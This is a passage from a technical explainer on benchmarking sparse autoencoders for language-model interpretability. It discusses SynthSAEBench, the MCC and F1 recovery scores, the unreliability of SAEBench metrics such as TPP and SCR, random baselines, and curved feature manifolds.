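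$$\mathcal L = \underbrace{\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda\sum_j f_j}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

"Reconstruction" here means rebuilding the activation, not recovering a target function. Its closest counterpart in the earlier tests is the fidelity error.

Several variants replace the sparsity term. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation, and BatchTopK keeps $k$ on average over a batch. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs are also trained to reconstruct the activation from only the first part of their list of latents, which encourages general features to come first. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next.

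### A synthetic model with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, skip the language model and generate the activations themselves:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i d_i + b.$$

The $d_i$ are the true directions in a 768-dimensional space, and $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is usually zero. There are more directions than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

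The features' firing rates follow a distribution that runs from 40 per cent of activations down to 0.05 per cent, and about 34 features are active at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which a child can fire only when its parent does and siblings never fire together. This imitates the way "golden retriever" applies only when "dog" does. There are also weak correlations between features.

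Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they believe that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. They score the result in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that agree best, and averages the cosine similarity of their directions:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} \lvert w_j^\top d_i\rvert,$$

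where $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. An SAE with 4,096 latents can therefore still score 1.

The second score measures how well a latent's firing matches that of the true feature whose direction is closest to its own. It treats the latent as a detector for that feature. Precision ($P$) is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is active, and recall ($R$) is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent also fires. The F1 score (unrelated to the function F1) combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged over latents.

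### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Three features are enough to show why a benchmark needs these scores. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be at right angles, and suppose that exactly two of them fire in every activation, each with strength 1 and every pair equally often. One SAE learns the three true directions. Another learns the three pairs:

$$w_1=\frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_2=\frac{d_2+d_3}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_3=\frac{d_1+d_3}{\sqrt2}.$$

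The activation $d_1+d_2$ is then just $\sqrt2\,w_1$, so the second SAE rebuilds everything perfectly with one latent at a time.

| | True directions | Pair directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity term | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Every latent in the second SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with two features. Each latent fires only when its matched feature does, but it misses half of that feature's firings. The second SAE nevertheless has the lower loss, because its sparsity term is smaller. If the feature strengths varied by a tenth, the pair directions would still explain over 98 per cent of the variance. A similar problem arises with hierarchical features. When "golden retriever" always comes with "dog", one latent for both incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents.

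### What the autoencoders recovered

No SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained recovered the features cleanly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, about 0.88, but were poor at reconstruction. Matching pursuit was best at reconstruction but poor on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations even better but recovered fewer of the true features, so it was evidently exploiting the overlap between directions.

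As a control, they trained logistic regressions directly on the activations to detect each of the 4,096 most frequent features. These reached an average F1 of 0.97, so the activations contained the information needed to detect these features in a form a linear model could use. But the regressions were trained with labels, which an SAE doesn't have, so this result does not show that an SAE could have done as well.

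In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a smaller synthetic model, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. With realistic, unequal firing rates, all four architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while BatchTopK found three features out of 3,200.

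The rankings are less certain than they appear in either paper. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, the mean cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. The two groups used different training settings and scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so the claim that Matryoshka recovers features best holds only for their set-up.

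A bad score could come from the encoder, which has to work out the strengths in a single step, or from the learned directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates the two with a search that finds the best sparse strengths for each activation. The search recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true directions, even where linear probes failed. It did no better than the SAE's own encoder when given the SAE's directions, which showed that the learned directions were the problem in those experiments.

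### Whether the usual scores track true quality

For real language models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores, many of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of them:

- **Sparse probing** picks the few latents most informative about a concept and measures how well a classifier does with those alone. A second version, sae-probes, uses 113 tasks instead of five.
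- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that the other classes are unaffected.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts from a classifier trained on biased data, for example with only male doctors. It switches off the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Automated interpretation** asks one language model to describe a latent and another to predict from the description when the latent fires.
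- **RAVEL** tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, and leave other facts alone.

The last two need real text, so Chanin could not test them on synthetic activations. For the others, he built matching tasks on SynthSAEBench and trained 35 SAEs, with five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. The table gives the rank correlation between each indirect score and each of the two true scores, for tasks about the 4,096 most frequent features.

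| Indirect score | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
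| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing scores follow MCC reasonably well, but they barely distinguish between SAEs at the top of the scale. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents is unrelated to MCC and tends to fall as F1 rises.

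When 10 latents are switched off, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although the metric otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. At 500 latents, better SAEs got worse scores, probably because the spurious attribute in these tasks consists of only one or two features, so switching off hundreds of latents destroys much else.

Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model, and that sparse probing's correlation fell to 0.00 on one variant. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem.

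The two true scores don't always agree. As more latents become active, F1 usually falls because latents fire when they shouldn't, while MCC holds steady or rises. Chanin counts an indirect score as successful if it tracks either one. This is a lenient standard, but TPP at 10 latents tracks neither.

His tests on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, support the same conclusion. With 500 latents switched off, TPP and SCR scores both got worse as training went on. TPP scores also varied by up to 39 per cent when he scored one unchanged SAE with different random seeds, compared with about 0.2 per cent for sae-probes. He concludes that nobody should use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs. He considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six, though poor at separating variants of one architecture.

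The sae-probes tasks and RAVEL, whose main score was also stable, support the strongest recent claim of progress. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, replace the encoder with repeated updates in which a latent that accounts for part of an activation weakens other latents that overlap with it. Their method, BeFOND, had the best MCC and F1 on SynthSAEBench, including on rare features. The benchmark suits BeFOND because the method assumes that activations are sums of directions that are either on or off, which is nearly how the benchmark generates them. (Chanin is also an author of the BeFOND paper.) The results on Gemma-2-2B are therefore more persuasive: BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, against 0.748 for BatchTopK with the same amount of training data.

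### Random and simpler baselines

Like distilled explanations, SAEs need controls to compare their scores with, and each control removes something different.

Chanin took a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its directions among the latents without changing the encoder. He also made a random SAE with the same number of active latents.

| SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretation | SCR | RAVEL |
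|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling isolates how much the directions contribute to a score. It doesn't change the scores for sparse probing and automated interpretation, because those depend only on when latents fire. The random SAE shows how much of a score comes from having thousands of latents to choose from, which accounts for most of the sparse probing score.

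Korznikov and colleagues went further and trained SAEs with one part held at random values. A frozen decoder keeps random directions, so only the firing can be learned. A frozen encoder keeps random firing patterns, apart from their thresholds, and learns the directions. A "soft-frozen" decoder may move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B:

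| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, but they compare the SAEs on each score with whichever baseline did best on that score. No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every score. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, with only three runs of each.

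The frozen decoder's good probing score is also unsurprising, because probing ignores the decoder's directions. The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowers this to 0.31, yet the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681. The objection therefore weakens their result, but an SAE can still do well on these tests with mostly random directions.

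In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, to separate what the model has learned from what is already in the text. In the larger models, SAEs trained on random transformers got interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on trained transformers. The scores dropped almost to chance when they gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so a consistent code for each word seems to be enough for a good score.

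Latents in random transformers tended to respond to one or a few words, while those in later layers of trained transformers responded to a wider range, a difference that the interpretability score does not reflect.

SAEs are clearly better than a simpler method at reconstructing activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with principal component analysis, which describes data using the directions of greatest variance. Both used 64 coefficients per activation, after the largest component was set aside. Across nine language models, standard SAEs left between 12 and 32 per cent of the variance unexplained, while principal components left between 21 and 64 per cent, even when the best 64 were chosen for each activation. This control isolates the benefit of a longer list of directions, but it cannot establish whether the directions are the right ones,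 as the three-feature example shows.

### Whether real activations are sums of sparse directions

SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction and that each activation is a sparse sum of these directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this a strength. They argue that an SAE that fails when the assumption is true is unlikely to work on a real model, and that the assumption can't be blamed for the failure.

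The argument works only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways, and that is uncertain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know the right number of features or amount of overlap. They estimate that the features in their data overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B. If real models have fewer features, or features arranged so that they are easier to separate, an SAE could do better on them than on the benchmark.

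A good score on synthetic features may not carry over to real ones, because there is evidence that some real features are not single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the days of the week lie on a loop in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and that temperatures, ages and colours also form curved shapes. Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

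Suppose the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle in the plane of two directions $u$ and $v$. Because latents cannot be negative, an SAE could use four latents, with directions $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, or the same four directions rotated together by any angle. It could also use seven latents, one for each day. All of these solutions reconstruct the days exactly, so there is no single set of directions to compare them with when computing MCC.

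Bhalla and colleagues made a synthetic benchmark of known curved shapes and tested whether a small group of latents could rebuild a whole shape. The SAEs did this best with about four active latents. SAEs with fewer active latents broke the shapes into pieces, and those with more spread each shape over many redundant latents. Someone who inspected those latents one by one would see narrow detectors and could easily miss the shape they form together.
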